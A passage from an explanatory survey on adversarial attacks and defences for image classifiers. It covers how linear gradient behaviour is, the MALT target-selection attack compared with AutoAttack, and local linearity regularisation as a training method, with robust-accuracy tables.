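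Melamed and colleagues then measured α in two large, adversarially trained classifiers, a WideResNet for CIFAR-100 at ε = 8/255 and a Swin-L transformer for ImageNet at ε = 4/255. They divided a perturbation of the full budget into 100 equal parts and computed the gradient after each. The gradient hardly changed in random directions. In the direction of the gradient, it changed very little from one part to the next, but these changes added up to a larger total than in random directions.

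The average α was nearly the same for both networks, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many input values. Melamed and colleagues take this as support for near-linearity in high dimensions. But comparing two networks with different designs and budgets can't show how α depends on dimension.

Melamed and colleagues also compared the scores along the path to an adversarial example with a linear forecast made at the clean image. The scores mostly followed the forecast's straight lines, but the fit was worse on an image on which AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, had failed. They suspect that images like this account for much of the variation in α. If so, the linear model is least reliable on the images that are hardest to attack.

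Ordinary networks are less linear than these. Hou and colleagues found that the gradients of ordinary networks can change much more from one step to the next. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ten small steps fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 about twice as often as a single step did.

### Choosing the target class with a linear model

A linear estimate can help choose the target class even when it is too inaccurate to provide the perturbation. The targeted part of AutoAttack tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, but the easiest class to reach may rank lower. MALT, by Melamed and colleagues, estimates the distance to each class with the same ratio as DeepFool, which is the gap between that class's score and the correct class's score, divided by the length of the gap's gradient. DeepFool computes this ratio at every step. MALT computes it only at the clean image, for the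 100 wrong classes with the highest scores, and keeps the nine with the smallest ratios. It then runs Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size, for 100 steps towards each of the nine until one succeeds. On one ImageNet photograph where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded with a target class that ranked 52nd by score.

The ratio gives the exact ℓ2 distance for a linear model. The experiments use ℓ∞ budgets, for which the exact distance has the ℓ1 norm of the gradient in the denominator, so the ranking is approximate even without curvature.

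The table shows robust accuracy on five of the nine networks tested. The test sets contain 10,000 images for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet.

| Network | AutoAttack | MALT | Extra images fooled | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 (CIFAR-100) | 38.83% | 38.79% | 4 | 3.4 times |
| WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-100) | 36.88% | 36.81% | 7 | 3.4 times |
| Swin-L (ImageNet) | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 | 5.2 times |
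| ConvNeXt-L (ImageNet) | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 | 5.2 times |
| ConvNeXt-B+ (ImageNet) | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 | 5.0 times |

According to Melamed and colleagues, MALT also fooled the networks on every image where AutoAttack succeeded. It fooled them on too few additional images to matter much, so its main advantage is speed.

MALT gets that advantage by leaving out AutoAttack's other attacks and keeping only targeted Auto-PGD. If no attack succeeds early, AutoAttack needs 9,727 forward and backward passes per image, including 5,000 for Square Attack and 1,800 for its nine targeted Auto-PGD runs. MALT needs 1,900, because it performs the same number of targeted runs and adds 100 backward passes to choose the target classes. Its better choice of classes lets it drop the other attacks without losing any successes.

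The accuracy of Swin-L stayed at 59.84% when MALT considered all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100. Replacing Auto-PGD with the targeted version of FAB raised it to 60.64%, so the attack still depends on a good search after it uses the linear model to choose a class. MALT can take up to 900 steps on a single image, so its success is evidence that linearisation ranks the classes well, but does not show how often a single step towards the chosen class would work.

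### Training a network to be linear

A developer can also make the linear forecast accurate by design. Qin and colleagues measure the largest error of the linearised loss within the budget,

γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δᵀ∇L(x)|, with the maximum over all ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

When CIFAR-10 networks were trained with one or two PGD steps, this error, γ, was around 10 during training, and the finished networks had 0% accuracy under a strong attack. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1 and accuracy was about 46%.

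Their method, local linearity regularisation, minimises

L(x) + λ · γ(ε, x) + μ · |δ*ᵀ∇L(x)|,

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear forecast is most wrong, and λ and μ set the weights of the two penalties. The first penalty makes the forecast accurate, and the second limits the change that it predicts. Finding δ* takes gradient steps, as adversarial training does, but far fewer. With only two steps and the second penalty switched off, a CIFAR-10 network reached 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack.

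Making a network linear can defend it, even though Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity for its weakness. A linear function is dangerous only if it is steep. The change in the loss within the budget is at most the predicted change plus γ, so the network is robust when both are small.

For the cross-entropy loss, a small γ also tends to keep the predicted change small. This loss is a curved function of the scores, so it can stay nearly linear around a correctly classified image only if the scores hardly change relative to one another. Apart from the error of a quadratic approximation, the predicted change is at most √(2γ/p_c), where p_c is the probability of the correct class. With γ = 0.01 and p_c = 0.9, that is about 0.15. The bound is weaker when the network gives the correct class a low probability.

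The next table compares three training methods on the same CIFAR-10 architecture at ε = 8/255. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that explicitly balances accuracy and robustness. The last attack listed targets each wrong class in turn.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Sign attack, 20 steps | Stronger attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.3% | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
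| TRADES | 88.1% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| Local linearity | 86.3% | 56.4% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

Accuracy falls by 8.1 points from the weakest attack to the strongest with adversarial training, and by 3.6 points with local linearity. Qin and colleagues argue that a weak attack is often sufficient to test a network with a nearly linear loss. The later AutoAttack result is almost identical to theirs, which supports their figure. But the drop doesn't measure curvature alone, because TRADES loses only 2.5 points without a linearity penalty, and the strongest attack differs in its targets as well as its amount of computation. The table also doesn't include a one-step attack, since even the weakest one takes 20 steps.

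On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, Qin and colleagues used two steps to find δ*, compared with 30 attack steps for adversarial training. Training took 7 hours instead of 36 on the same 128 processors. Their network had 47.0% accuracy under attack, against 39.7% for the adversarially trained one, and 72.7% on clean images, against 69.2%. These accuracies are for the first 1,000 test images.

The method did not work at ε = 16/255. Even with ten steps, accuracy under attack was 6.1%, about the same as with adversarial training, while clean accuracy fell to 51.2%. Qin and colleagues suspect that the budget is too large, because the attacked images visibly contained parts of objects from other classes.

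*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) uses the same kind of penalty against catastrophic overfitting. It penalises the forecast error at the attacked image and also scales the step size, whereas GradAlign penalises changes in the gradient's direction.
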